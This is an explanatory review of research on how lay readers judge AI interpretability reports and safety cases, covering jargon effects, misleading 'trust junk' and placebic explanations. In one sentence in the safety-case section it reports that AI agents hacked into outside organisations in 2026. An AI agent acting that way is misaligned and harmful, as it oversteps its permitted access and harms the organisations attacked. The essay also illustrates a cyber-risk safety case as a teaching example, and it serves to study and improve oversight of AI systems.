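# How non-specialists read interpretability reports and AI safety cases

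## The documents and the people who must judge them

Specialists write interpretability reports and safety cases about AI systems. In an interpretability report, researchers explain why a system behaves as it does, either by describing what happens inside it or by identifying which inputs drove one of its outputs. In a safety case, a developer argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers also publish system cards, which document a model's capabilities, safety tests, limitations and safeguards, according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

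Experts write most interpretability reports and AI safety cases, and other experts read them. But a juror, a government official or a member of the public may also have to act on them, usually without any technical training in AI. It is unclear whether these readers can tell a sound explanation from a flawed one, and the answer may depend on which document they are reading.

### Interpretability reports

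Chatbots run on neural networks, large webs of simple calculations whose settings are learned from data rather than written by a programmer. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain these networks by studying their internal workings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's goal as finding the mechanism behind a behaviour, meaning the parts and activities that are organised to produce it. Researchers are most interested in features, which are patterns inside the network that correspond to something outside it, such as the colour red or the Golden Gate Bridge, and that the network uses in its task. A circuit is a group of connected parts that together do one job. The paper adds that the field's explanations are meant for researchers and developers, so lay readers are usually not the intended audience for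 these reports.

To show that a part of a model matters, researchers interfere with it. They can switch it off and see whether the behaviour disappears, or swap its contents for something else. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the swap on the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Given "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model continues with "Rome". The researchers then ran the same sentence about the Eiffel Tower, copied the model's internal state from one spot partway through that calculation, and inserted it at the matching spot in the Colosseum run. The model now answered "Paris", so that one state was enough to change the answer.

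The result is striking but supports only a narrow conclusion. The model may also hold the information elsewhere, and the same spot may not matter for other pairs of landmarks. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the swap at many locations and with many pairs of sentences. Experts supply these limits from habit, but, as Lincroft and colleagues point out, the output doesn't mark them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, include in their definition of a mechanistic explanation that it must be falsifiable, which means that some experiment could prove it wrong. A lay reader can at least ask what that experiment would be.

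Other reports explain a single decision. If a bank's model refuses a loan, the report might list the inputs that counted most, such as a short credit history and heavy debts. Or it might say that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed £2,000 less. Both explanations apply only to this applicant, and neither describes any part inside the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) used the first kind. Participants saw a factual claim, an AI system's verdict on it, and the evidence, with highlighting on the parts that had raised or lowered the system's certainty. They then decided whether to rely on the verdict.

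Accounts like these are easier to read because readers don't have to learn what a feature is, but readers can easily infer too much from them. Lincroft and colleagues cite research in which people assumed that highlighted regions of an input had caused an output when the model had not relied on those regions.

### Safety cases

Safety cases long predate modern AI. The British nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* quotes a standard definition, which requires an organised argument, supported by evidence, that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid" in showing that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The definition leaves open who must be able to understand the argument.

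For AI, one worked example concerns cyberattacks. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, start from a published template whose top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two further claims support it. One is that the system would give no extra help to attackers who use conventional methods, even with its safeguards removed; the other is that it poses no risk of novel attacks. Cut down to a single attack, and with invented results, a case of this type fits into five lines:

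1. Claim: Model M cannot break into a company's network and copy its customer records.
2. Argument: The attack takes three steps (getting in, reaching the right machine, getting the records out), so a model that cannot do one of them cannot carry out the attack.
3. Evidence: In 200 attempts on a replica of such a network, with its safeguards removed, the model often got in but never reached the right machine.
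4. Evidence: Outside testers, who gave the model the tools of a skilled attacker, got the same result.
5. Remaining doubt: A real network may have weaknesses that the replica lacked.

Line 2 is the line readers are most likely to skip, but the case depends on it. Without it, the reader has to guess why the test result supports the conclusion. Feakins and colleagues found this gap in a published cyber case, which gives evidence for its claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks but no argument connecting the two.

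Barrett and colleagues call this kind of case an inability argument, meaning that the system is safe because it could not do the harm if it tried. Developers can no longer make that argument for some systems. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organisations in 2026. If a system can do the harm, its developer has to argue instead that the controls will hold, or that the system will not misuse the ability. Both arguments seem harder for a layperson to judge than a list of failed attempts.

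### Three readers and what each decides

Jurors in an American civil case may have to assign percentages of fault, which the judge then turns into damages. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 mock jurors to read short accounts of harm involving generative AI and divide the fault among the victim, the company deploying the system, its user and the system itself. About 36% of them put some of the blame on the AI system. The law does not allow this, because the system is not a legal person. When the researchers explained this, the blame often moved to the victim or the user (in 27% to 73% of the relevant responses, depending on how one counts). A juror who understands an expert's account of what went wrong inside a machine therefore still has to decide which person or company was careless, and the account may not help with that.

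The official decides whether to grant permission or impose a sanction. Governments seldom audit AI companies themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says they set standards and enforce them after a violation, so an official may read an auditor's conclusions more often than raw test results. Company executives face a similar decision about release, and Barrett and colleagues warn that they too may have a limited technical background. Some designers now write for such readers. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents test results in a default view meant for regulators and other non-technical readers, which describes gaps in the technical record in plain sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

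Members of the public decide whether to use a system and whether to support or oppose its use by others. They have the least help, because they see only what the developer chose to publish and what journalists wrote about it. A juror, by contrast, hears the other side's expert, and an official can demand more documents.

### Four outcomes that come apart

Comprehension is what a reader can correctly restate, apply or predict after reading, as shown by a test. Satisfaction is how good or complete the explanation feels. Acceptance means believing the conclusion or acting on it. Calibrated acceptance means accepting sound explanations more often than flawed ones. (Statisticians use "calibration" for something else, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen.)

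Suppose an official rates the five-line case above six out of seven for clarity and approves the model. Her satisfaction and acceptance are both high. A colleague then asks her what would follow if the model had reached the right machine in half of its attempts but had never got the records out. She replies that the case would collapse. She has not understood line 2, because the model would still fail at one of the three steps and the claim would stand.

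Her approval of one document cannot show whether her acceptance is calibrated. For that she needs a flawed case to compare, for instance one in which the testers left the safeguards on, so that the model's failure might come from a barrier that an attacker could remove. If she approves that one as well, her approval carries no information about quality. Over many documents the natural measure is a difference:

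share of sound cases accepted − share of flawed cases accepted

An official who approves 90% of the sound cases and 80% of the flawed ones scores 10 points, the difference between the two rates. A stricter colleague who approves 60% of the sound cases and 10% of the flawed ones scores 50, though she rejects many more of the cases developers submit.

An official who understood none of the argument but always deferred to a competent and honest auditor would score very well on this measure. Even a full understanding of the document could still leave a reader unaware of a flaw that lay outside it. If lay readers can reach calibrated acceptance through somebody they have reason to trust, then teaching them what a feature is may be the wrong goal for developers.

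### How much direct evidence exists

No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 has tested what lay readers understood after reading a mechanistic interpretability report or a frontier AI safety case, though one may exist. In their review of interpretability research, Lincroft and colleagues also report that almost all the evidence on how users read interpretability output comes from other kinds of explanation.

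Their own experiment is the closest evidence. They recruited 61 people with no formal background in AI. About half used PatchLens, a browser tool for doing swaps like the Colosseum one, and the rest used Transformer Explainer, an interactive diagram of how a language model works. Everyone then answered 13 multiple-choice questions. The PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers and the other group 8.66, a difference too uncertain to show which tool taught more (the 95% interval runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers for the PatchLens group to 0.34 more). Yet the PatchLens group rated its own understanding slightly higher, at 3.45 out of 5 against 3.30. Neither difference is firm, so the study is at most a hint that people's sense of how well they understand can differ from how well they score. The questions also covered how language models produce text in general, so the study did not test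 how people decide whether to believe a finding.

A workshop that the same team ran earlier came closer to that decision. Thirteen philosophy graduate students used an interpretability technique that displays a model's intermediate states as words. When the researchers asked what they thought of such techniques, several declined to take a view or said they trusted the method because of their dealings with the people running the session. The group was too small to prove much, but a juror listening to a likeable expert witness is in much the same position.

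Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, had 80 people design a chatbot for emotional support. Some of them saw a chart, computed from the model's internal activity, that predicted how empathetic, flattering or toxic the bot would be. They rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7. They also ended with more trust in their chatbot than the control group (5.60 against 5.13, p = .042), which the researchers present as an effect of the chart. The evidence for that effect is weak, because this was the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons to reach significance, and the change in trust from before to after did not differ between the groups. The chart also did not change how often people revised their designs or how well they thought they could predict the bot's behaviour. The researchers did not test whether people's actual predictions improved after seeing it.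 An earlier project, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), showed users what a chatbot had internally inferred about them and recorded reactions ranging from interest to unease.

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study for safety documents. Its 235 participants included AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public. They read either a short card or a full impact assessment report, then wrote an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system. All three groups worked faster and wrote better emails with the card. Writing a good email takes some comprehension, so this is stronger evidence than a rating of clarity, though a well-written email can still back the wrong side. But an impact assessment is mainly a list of risks, benefits and remedies, with no chain of argument for a reader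 to test.

### The evidence that stands in

Research on neighbouring problems has to fill the gap, and each body of it differs from the real case somewhere important.

The largest share of the evidence comes from studies of explanations for simpler AI systems, such as programs that recommend products or classify images. Many of these studies are small. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) lists studies of non-experts with 17, 25 and 60 participants. They are useful because the task often has a right answer, so researchers can see when an explanation led someone to follow a mistaken system. But the explanations are short and concern single outputs, and the participant is a user deciding whether to take advice, which is easier than judging whether a whole system is safe. Some of the studies also measure only participants' impressions. *Can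 AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss and Schmitt, 2026) found with 128 participants that adding AI-written text to technical charts raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 on five-point scales. Perceived understanding is closer to satisfaction than to comprehension, as those terms are used above.

Research on forensic testimony covers the relevant kind of reader and decision, a juror judging an expert's testimony in a dispute, but the subject matter is different. A fingerprint or DNA examiner testifies that a trace matches a person, whereas an interpretability researcher would have to explain why a machine behaved as it did, using methods with a far shorter record in court. Psychologists have studied how jargon and irrelevant technical detail affect people's judgement of an explanation, but mostly with short passages and readers who had nothing at stake.

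In mock-jury studies of AI, such as that of Nguyen and colleagues, participants perform a realistic legal task but receive the facts in a single paragraph. Real jurors would have to work out those facts from the testimony of opposing experts.

Finally, some studies involve specialists. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out a method for assessing whether decision-makers understand a safety case. A team of four with backgrounds in fields such as safety engineering and philosophy has tried the method. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with people who work with structured safety arguments. Many liked the diagrams engineers use for these arguments, but 21% expressed negative opinions, and one complained that the notation adds "all kinds of stuff" that an argument does not need.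 If the diagrams can distract people who use them at work, they will probably be no easier for an official seeing one for the first time, though that is a guess from a handful of interviews.

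## How people judge a technical explanation they cannot follow

Technical language can confuse readers and still satisfy them. Jargon makes a nearly empty explanation seem better but does little or nothing for a good one. For a lay reader of a safety case, this is worse than confusion alone, because she may not notice that she hasn't understood the explanation.

### What jargon does to an empty explanation

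*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants. In the first, people read short answers to questions such as why some sweets give off light when crushed. The answers were circular, in that they only restated the fact to be explained. The plain answer was that crushing the sweets can result in visible light. A second version added that charged leptons collide and that the light consists of electromagnetic waves. A third replaced ordinary words with technical ones and was about as short as the plain version.

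Two more experiments repeated the design with better explanations of the same phenomena. One set of explanations gave part of a mechanism, and the other gave every step from cause to effect. Participants rated how satisfying and how comprehensible each explanation was from 1 to 7. The table shows the plain version's rating and how much jargon changed it. An asterisk marks a change too small to distinguish from zero.

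| Explanation | Satisfaction, plain | Jargon added | Jargon replacing plain words | Comprehensibility, plain | Jargon added | Jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 | 4.25 | −0.10* | −0.48 |
| Partial | 3.91 | −0.02* | −0.31 | 4.82 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | 4.40 | −0.08* | −0.39 | 5.23 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Jargon raised satisfaction only for the circular explanations. When technical words replaced plain ones there, readers were more satisfied with a text that they also found harder to follow. (Comprehensibility is a self-rating too. Nobody tested what these readers had understood.)

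Even with added jargon, the circular explanations scored lower than the complete ones, at about 3.5 against 4.3, but the gap halved from 1.6 points to 0.8. These figures are rough because they compare separate groups of people. A later experiment with 1,014 participants included both kinds of explanation and produced the same pattern. Jargon raised the scores of circular explanations by 0.80 points and did not detectably change the scores of complete ones. If an official approves the documents that satisfy her, and every developer writes in jargon, she will probably get worse at telling sound cases from flawed ones.

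Cruz and Lombrozo think readers assume that jargon fills a gap in the explanation. One of their questions was why food waste in landfills increases greenhouse gas emissions. The circular answer without jargon was that the waste undergoes chemical transformations that produce greenhouse gases, and readers noticed something was missing. When the researchers added "specifically, hydrolysis and acidogenesis", readers reported fewer gaps, although the two words tell most laypeople nothing about how the gas forms. The drop in perceived gaps accounted statistically for part of the rise in readers' satisfaction with the explanation.

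Some readers may have known the words and learned something from them, so the researchers scrambled the letters, turning "hydrolysis" into "dryholysis". The nonsense words also raised readers' satisfaction, and did so again when the explanations appeared as social media posts.

Jargon may satisfy readers partly because they take it as a sign that an expert wrote the text. Participants credited the source of a jargon-filled explanation with more expertise, and this increase was larger for circular explanations than for complete ones. But perceived expertise alone cannot explain the pattern, because it also rose for complete explanations, where satisfaction did not.

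Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that a layperson may treat an unknown term as a placeholder for knowledge that somebody else has. In their first three experiments, jargon made readers more inclined to ask an expert before deciding whether the explanation was true. That is sensible for an official who can consult an auditor, but a juror has only the experts the parties have called.

### Brain circuits and model circuits

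Interpretability researchers often explain a chatbot's behaviour by identifying the parts of the network that produced it. For almost twenty years, psychologists have studied a closely related kind of explanation, one that mentions the brain.

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people good and circular explanations of psychological findings, such as the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. In some versions, the researchers added that brain scans trace this error to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge, which does not explain why people make the error. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results. The 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students rated circular explanations higher when the brain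 was mentioned. The 48 experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower when the irrelevant material was included.

Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, tested whether irrelevant detail makes explanations more appealing only when it is about the brain. They had 259 people rate explanations from six sciences on a scale from −3 to +3. About half the participants read versions with irrelevant detail from a more basic science, such as a remark about testosterone in an explanation of why male lizards bob their heads. The extra detail raised the average rating from 1.04 to 1.26. Quality had a much larger effect, with good explanations averaging 1.76 and bad ones 0.53. Among the online workers in the sample, the detail raised ratings of bad explanations from 0.52 to 0.99 and barely changed ratings of good ones. The detail lowered ratings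 of social science explanations. Hopkins and colleagues concluded that people have a general preference for reductive explanations, which refer to smaller parts or more fundamental processes.

That general conclusion has not held up well. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that used similar and sometimes identical materials and did not reproduce the effect. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists another failed attempt, from a collection of student projects, in its entry *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*. That attempt deserves less weight because it also failed to detect the difference between good and bad explanations, which was very large in the original study. It was probably too insensitive to find a smaller effect.

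The narrower claim about the brain has stronger support. Väth and colleagues describe a 2024 meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin that pooled 60 experiments with 13,800 participants and found a small but statistically significant effect on laypeople. In Väth and colleagues' own online study of 430 people, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise.

But the effect is not consistent across examples. Väth and colleagues also ran a classroom exercise with 887 biology and biochemistry students between 2008 and 2022, using a single finding. In that exercise, the irrelevant neuroscience lowered the rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28, on a scale from −2 to +2, and barely changed the rating of the bad one. Readers' existing beliefs also matter. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, Scurich and Shniderman (2014) found that people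 judged the same neuroscience study sound when its result suited their views and poor when it contradicted them.

Pictures seem to matter less than early reports suggested. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, reviewed the claim that brain images unduly sway people and found little evidence for it. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) tested 385 students in four experiments. In the first, irrelevant text about the brain raised students' ratings of explanations, and adding brain scans to the text had no further effect. If this carries over to AI, irrelevant technical text in an interpretability report is more likely to sway readers unduly than a circuit diagram is.

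Plainer vocabulary may not solve the problem either. Hopkins and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which "fMRI imaging" was no more persuasive than "brain scans". Readers apparently responded to the mention of the brain, whatever the wording. A developer who replaces "attention heads" with "parts of the model" might therefore keep most of the explanation's original appeal, deserved or not.

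Suppose researchers report that a chatbot refused a request because its refusal circuit became active. If they gave the circuit that name only because it is active whenever the model refuses, the explanation is as circular as the one about the sweets. But if they switched the circuit off and the model began to comply, the explanation is real, though possibly incomplete. The report could contain the same sentence in either case. The name may make the explanation more persuasive. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018), in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, cite research in which people preferred explanations that attached an empty label to the phenomenon.

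The neuroscience results suggest that mentioning circuits would make the circular explanation look slightly better to lay readers, though not with every example. This is a guess by analogy, and the two cases differ because laypeople have heard of the frontal lobe and know that brains produce behaviour, while many don't know what is inside a language model. They might therefore find the circuit less impressive, or be even less likely to notice that it explains nothing.

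### Thinking one has understood

In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's belief that they understand something much more deeply than they do. Someone may feel sure they know how a zip works until they have to write down how the teeth lock.

Chromik and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion among people reading explanations of how much each input had contributed to a single AI decision. According to *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024), readers used these explanations to draw conclusions about how the system behaved in general. For example, a reader who learned that a short credit history counted most against one loan applicant might conclude that the bank's model gives credit history the most weight for every applicant.

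Xuan and colleagues then studied such errors more widely. They showed 200 participants four kinds of explanation for two simple models. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it covered and another about something it left open. The models were simple enough for the researchers to be certain that every explanation was accurate, so any false conclusion was the reader's mistake.

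One of the four kinds was the counterfactual, which gives the smallest change that would have reversed a decision, such as owing £2,000 less. This does not show whether debt was the most important factor, because debt may only have been the easiest one to change. A reader can therefore understand the explanation and still form a false belief about the model.

For all four kinds of explanation, participants found it easier to recognise what they could conclude from an explanation than what they could not. They understood charts that ranked the inputs by importance and pictures that mapped the model's decisions better than counterfactuals and descriptions of the model's structure, but they also drew more unsupported conclusions from the charts and pictures.

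Participants who correctly understood what an explanation told them were more confident than those who didn't, but participants who missed what it left open were also more confident than those who noticed. An official who asks her most confident adviser what a chart implies may therefore get an answer that overlooks the chart's limits.

Developers should still write clearly. An obscure explanation leaves readers less to exaggerate only because they learn less from it. Xuan and colleagues propose that designers state an explanation's limits outright. A report on the experiment in which researchers changed "Rome" to "Paris" for the Colosseum would then add that the swap worked at one spot in the model and for one pair of landmarks.

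Another remedy is to make readers explain the matter themselves. In the first of two forms that Cruz and Lombrozo tried, participants rated an explanation, spent at least 30 seconds answering a question about it, and rated it again. Only the complete explanations contained the answer, so readers of the circular ones had to face what was missing. For circular explanations, the increase in satisfaction associated with jargon fell from about 0.95 points to 0.55.

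In the second, 512 people read circular explanations and then wrote their own. After writing, they were 0.42 points less satisfied with the jargon versions and slightly more satisfied with the plain ones, so jargon's advantage fell from about 1.1 points to 0.5. The 374 participants who made a serious attempt used jargon in only 22% of the explanations they wrote after reading it.

About half of the effect remained in both experiments, so this only partly solves the problem, but it takes little effort. An official could write two sentences on why a model's failure to reach the right machine means that it cannot steal the customer records. If all she can write is that the tests showed it was safe, she has learned that she cannot yet explain how the first point leads to the second.

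Finding the gap may not change her decision, though. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* tested a well-known claim that trying to explain how a policy works makes people's political views less extreme. Three replications, with 306, 405 and 343 participants, did not support it. Cruz and Lombrozo measured how people rated an explanation, which is quite different from what they would approve. An official who already wanted to release the model might admit that she cannot explain the argument and still approve the release.

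### When difficulty puts readers off

In the findings covered so far, jargon has mostly made readers think better of a text. Communication researchers have found the opposite, and they usually explain it by processing fluency, which Bullock and colleagues (2019) define as the ease or difficulty with which people process new information. On this account, readers notice that a text is hard to read, and that feeling affects whatever they judge next.

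Hillary Shulman, one of Bullock's co-authors, described their findings in Social Science Space's *Jargon May Be Even Worse for Communicating Complexity Than You Thought* (2020). Readers who struggled with jargon began to argue mentally against the text. Those who found the text easy were more persuaded by it and more likely to support the technologies it described. Defining the terms did not help, because by then readers felt the message was meant for someone else. A glossary at the back of a system card is therefore unlikely to make it accessible.

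Bullock has since tested the idea in a mock-juror experiment, published in March 2026. More than 1,000 people imagined that they were jurors and read expert testimony from a fraud case. Temple Law's *You Mean He Ran Away From the Car?* lists some of the wording. Half the participants read about "fraudulent conveyances", "embezzlement" and "escheatment reporting", and the other half about "debt transfers", "theft" and "property reporting". The two transcripts were equally long.

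Participants found the technical version harder to process, and those who found the testimony harder voted guilty more often. They were also less confident in their verdicts, felt less capable as jurors and trusted the judicial system less. In Bullock's interpretation, testimony that is hard to follow makes people uncomfortable, and they mistakenly blame the defendant for that discomfort.

The guilty votes have several possible explanations. The researchers assigned the wording at random, but not how difficult each person found it, so people who struggled may have differed in other ways that made them readier to convict. The wordings also differed somewhat in meaning. "Fraudulent conveyances" contains an accusation that "debt transfers" lacks, although "theft" is blunter than "embezzlement" and might have the opposite effect. If jurors took the expert to be supporting the prosecution, a higher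 conviction rate could also mean that the jargon made her more convincing, much as it made circular explanations more satisfying. The drop in confidence fits Bullock's interpretation better and has fewer rival explanations.

University of Florida's *Legal jargon increases guilty verdicts, reduces trust in judicial system* (2026) lists glossaries and plain-language summaries of expert testimony among her proposed remedies. The summaries seem more likely to help, given what Shulman reported about definitions.

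Making a text harder to read does not seem to make people think harder about it. An influential early study suggested that it did, using a reasoning test printed in a hard-to-read font. Collins, in *The study that just won't die*, describes later attempts to repeat the study, in which the fonts had no effect on scores across 17 studies and 7,365 people. Difficult vocabulary is a different obstacle from a difficult font, but nobody should defend a dense safety case by claiming that it makes officials pay closer attention.

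### Whether the results conflict

The findings conflict partly because the studies asked people to judge different things. Cruz and Lombrozo asked about the explanation, while Bullock asked about a defendant, the jurors' own performance and the courts. A person could easily think an expert's account sounded thorough, feel stupid for not following it, and resent the court for putting her in that position.

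Jargon can make an author seem more expert but less trustworthy. It made the source look more expert in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments. In *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, a survey of 1,192 people, avoiding jargon improved readers' view of the author's integrity and benevolence. A jargon-heavy report from a developer might thus persuade the public that its engineers are clever while making them seem less honest. Earlier researchers had reported that easy texts make laypeople too sure of their own judgement and less willing to consult an expert, but the survey did not find this effect. That is some reassurance for developers who worry that simplifying a report will make readers overconfident, though the earlier findings are still evidence for that concern.

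Differences in what readers were asked to judge do not fully explain the conflicting results. Cruz and Lombrozo asked about satisfaction throughout, and replacing plain words with jargon made circular explanations more satisfying and complete ones less so. Findings on how readers judge themselves conflict more directly. Bullock's mock jurors felt less capable after reading jargon, and *Jargon in the Workplace Reduces Processing Fluency (2025)* reports a similar loss of confidence among employees. But participants in Cruz and Lombrozo's writing experiment rated their ability to explain a phenomenon about 0.8 points higher after reading about it in jargon.

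Timing might account for this. Once those participants had written an explanation, their advantage shrank to about 0.2 points. The mock jurors had to reach a verdict, so they too had found out what they could do with the testimony. Length might also matter. In the main experiments, the circular explanations with added jargon were 15 to 30 words long and contained one or two technical phrases each, while Bullock's participants read testimony with many unfamiliar terms. A single unfamiliar term can make an explanation seem complete, but a page of them may make it seem impossible to follow. No experiment here varied the amount of jargon in a long document, so this is a conjecture.

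The closest study to a direct test is *Linguistic Complexity, Information Processing, and Public Acceptance of Supreme Court Decisions* (Hansford and Coe, 2019), which varied the language used to describe two US Supreme Court rulings. For the less polarising ruling, complex language could reduce acceptance. Legal terminology increased it. This is stronger evidence than a satisfaction rating because participants were accepting or rejecting a decision. The results suggest that specialist words can add authority, that the effort of reading reduces it, and that acceptance depends on which effect is stronger. Bullock's experiment doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because the specialist words themselves made the text harder to read.

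On this reading, the document most likely to mislead an official is short and easy to read, with a technical phrase in place of an argument. Suppose a developer replaced line 2 of the five-line cyber case, the one about the three steps of the attack, with "Capability elicitation confirms the absence of lateral movement". This means only that the model failed to get from one machine to another in tests. The sentence doesn't explain why that failure would stop an attack, but a reader who noticed a gap in the plain version might now believe the developer had filled it. Forty pages of such sentences could instead make an official doubt a sound case, because she may tire of reading, lose confidence in her own judgement and start to distrust the people who wrote it.

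## When an explanation raises or lowers trust in a system

Readers who like an explanation may go on to trust the system it describes even when the system is bad, and a poor explanation can lead them to trust a good system less than it deserves. Trust is also different from reliance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes trust as an attitude towards an agent under uncertainty and reliance as a choice about what to do. For example, an official with a deadline the next day can approve a model she distrusts.

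Explanations seem to raise trust largely by making readers feel that they understand. Truss and Schmitt found that AI-written text beside technical charts raised both perceived understanding and trust. In a separate check with 63 people and text from GPT-4o, perceived understanding rose by 0.43 points and trust by 0.30. After they adjusted for the rise in perceived understanding, the text's effect on trust was only 0.05 points, which could not be distinguished from zero. The influence could also run the other way, since people who already trusted a chart may have been more willing to say they understood it. But if the feeling of understanding does come first, readers' trust depends on how well they think they understand, which they often misjudge.

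### True facts about a discriminatory model

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested whether accurate information can make people trust a model that nobody should use. Their model predicted that law graduates who were Black men would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time, so the model's 93.7% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds.

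In the experiment, 83 people saw a model's predictions for eight candidates and judged whether each would pass an exam. The model used a rule that failed every Black man. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction, and a note on who had built the model, including the name of a prestigious university. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. The third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates. All the information was true, but the researchers hid the rule by leaving out the statistics that would have exposed it and by showing the similar candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions.

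The third group agreed with the model on 82.6% of candidates, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. By the paper's measure of overreliance, they also followed the model's mistakes more often (89.3% against 75.3%). They rated their trust at 25.3 on a combined scale, compared with 16.8 in the group with the least information. In that group, 12 of the 28 participants mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, more than in either other group. No participant worked out the rule.

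The effect on perceived fairness was weaker. Ratings of the model's fairness across races rose from 3.9 to 4.8 out of 7 in the groups with more information, but ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ detectably. The sample was small. The third group received the charts and the similar candidates together, so it is unclear whether one of them or the amount of information caused the difference. The candidates' scores were also relevant to the participants' task of predicting exam results, which might explain some of the agreement but is a poor reason to trust a model that ignored the scores. The experiment also had no fair model for comparison, so the same charts might have raised trust in a good model just as much.

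Correll and colleagues call such material "trust junk", a term from earlier work for displays that increase trust without any meaningful connection to the model. Developers could fill a system card with trust junk without writing anything false. A reader can check for it by asking whether each fact would be different if the system were unsafe. The charts of the candidates' scores would have looked the same whatever rule the model followed, so they were not evidence about the rule.

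### Explanations with nothing in them

Psychologists have also tested reasons that, unlike trust junk, contain no information. In the first of these experiments, by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people who were about to use a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said it was "because I have to make copies".

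Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same thing with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten participants received no explanations, ten received real ones about calories and nutritional values, and ten received empty ones, such as the statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

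On nearly every question about trust, the typical answer was higher in both groups that received explanations than in the group that received none. Four of the ten people in each group with explanations chose the salad, and nobody did in the group without them. The difference could be chance because the groups were so small, and Eiband and colleagues describe their results without testing them statistically. The empty explanation of the lunch menu gave no real reason for the recommendation, but it did promise people that they would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have responded to the promise and hardly noticed the "because".

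*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used a stricter form of empty explanation, written by a language model. Participants judged how large a prediction error was. Some also read an explanation written for that prediction, and others read one written for a different prediction. Accuracy was 45.0% with no explanation, 47.9% with the matching one and 45.8% with the mismatched one, differences too small to support a conclusion. The matching explanation raised confidence from 3.81 to 3.95 without detectably improving accuracy. Confidence was 3.90 with the mismatched explanation, but that increase just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .051), so it is at most suggestive evidence of an effect.

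Bad explanations can lower people's trust in a system. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, participants guessed whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer people followed the AI when it came with a bogus explanation. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) gave people explanations of how a system classified images. When the explanations made little sense to a human, people underestimated the system's accuracy, regardless of the accuracy they had observed.

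The results may differ because anyone can look at a picture or listen to a song and notice that the stated reason is silly, while few people can do this with a calculation of nutritional values. Lay readers of an interpretability report are more like the diet app's users, because they have no view about what should happen inside a neural network. But Nourani and colleagues' result is a problem for honest developers too. A network may reach correct answers using patterns that no person would use, and a faithful description of those patterns could lead readers to trust it less than its record justifies.

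### Numbers as a sign of intelligence

Training in AI may not protect people from being impressed by information they cannot interpret. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 online workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Both groups watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded explorers. The robots made identical moves and differed only in how they accounted for them. One gave reasons in words, one only announced its moves ("I will stand still"), and one displayed five unlabelled numbers. The numbers were the robot's estimates of how good each possible move was, but even a reader who knew this could not learn from them why one move was better than another.

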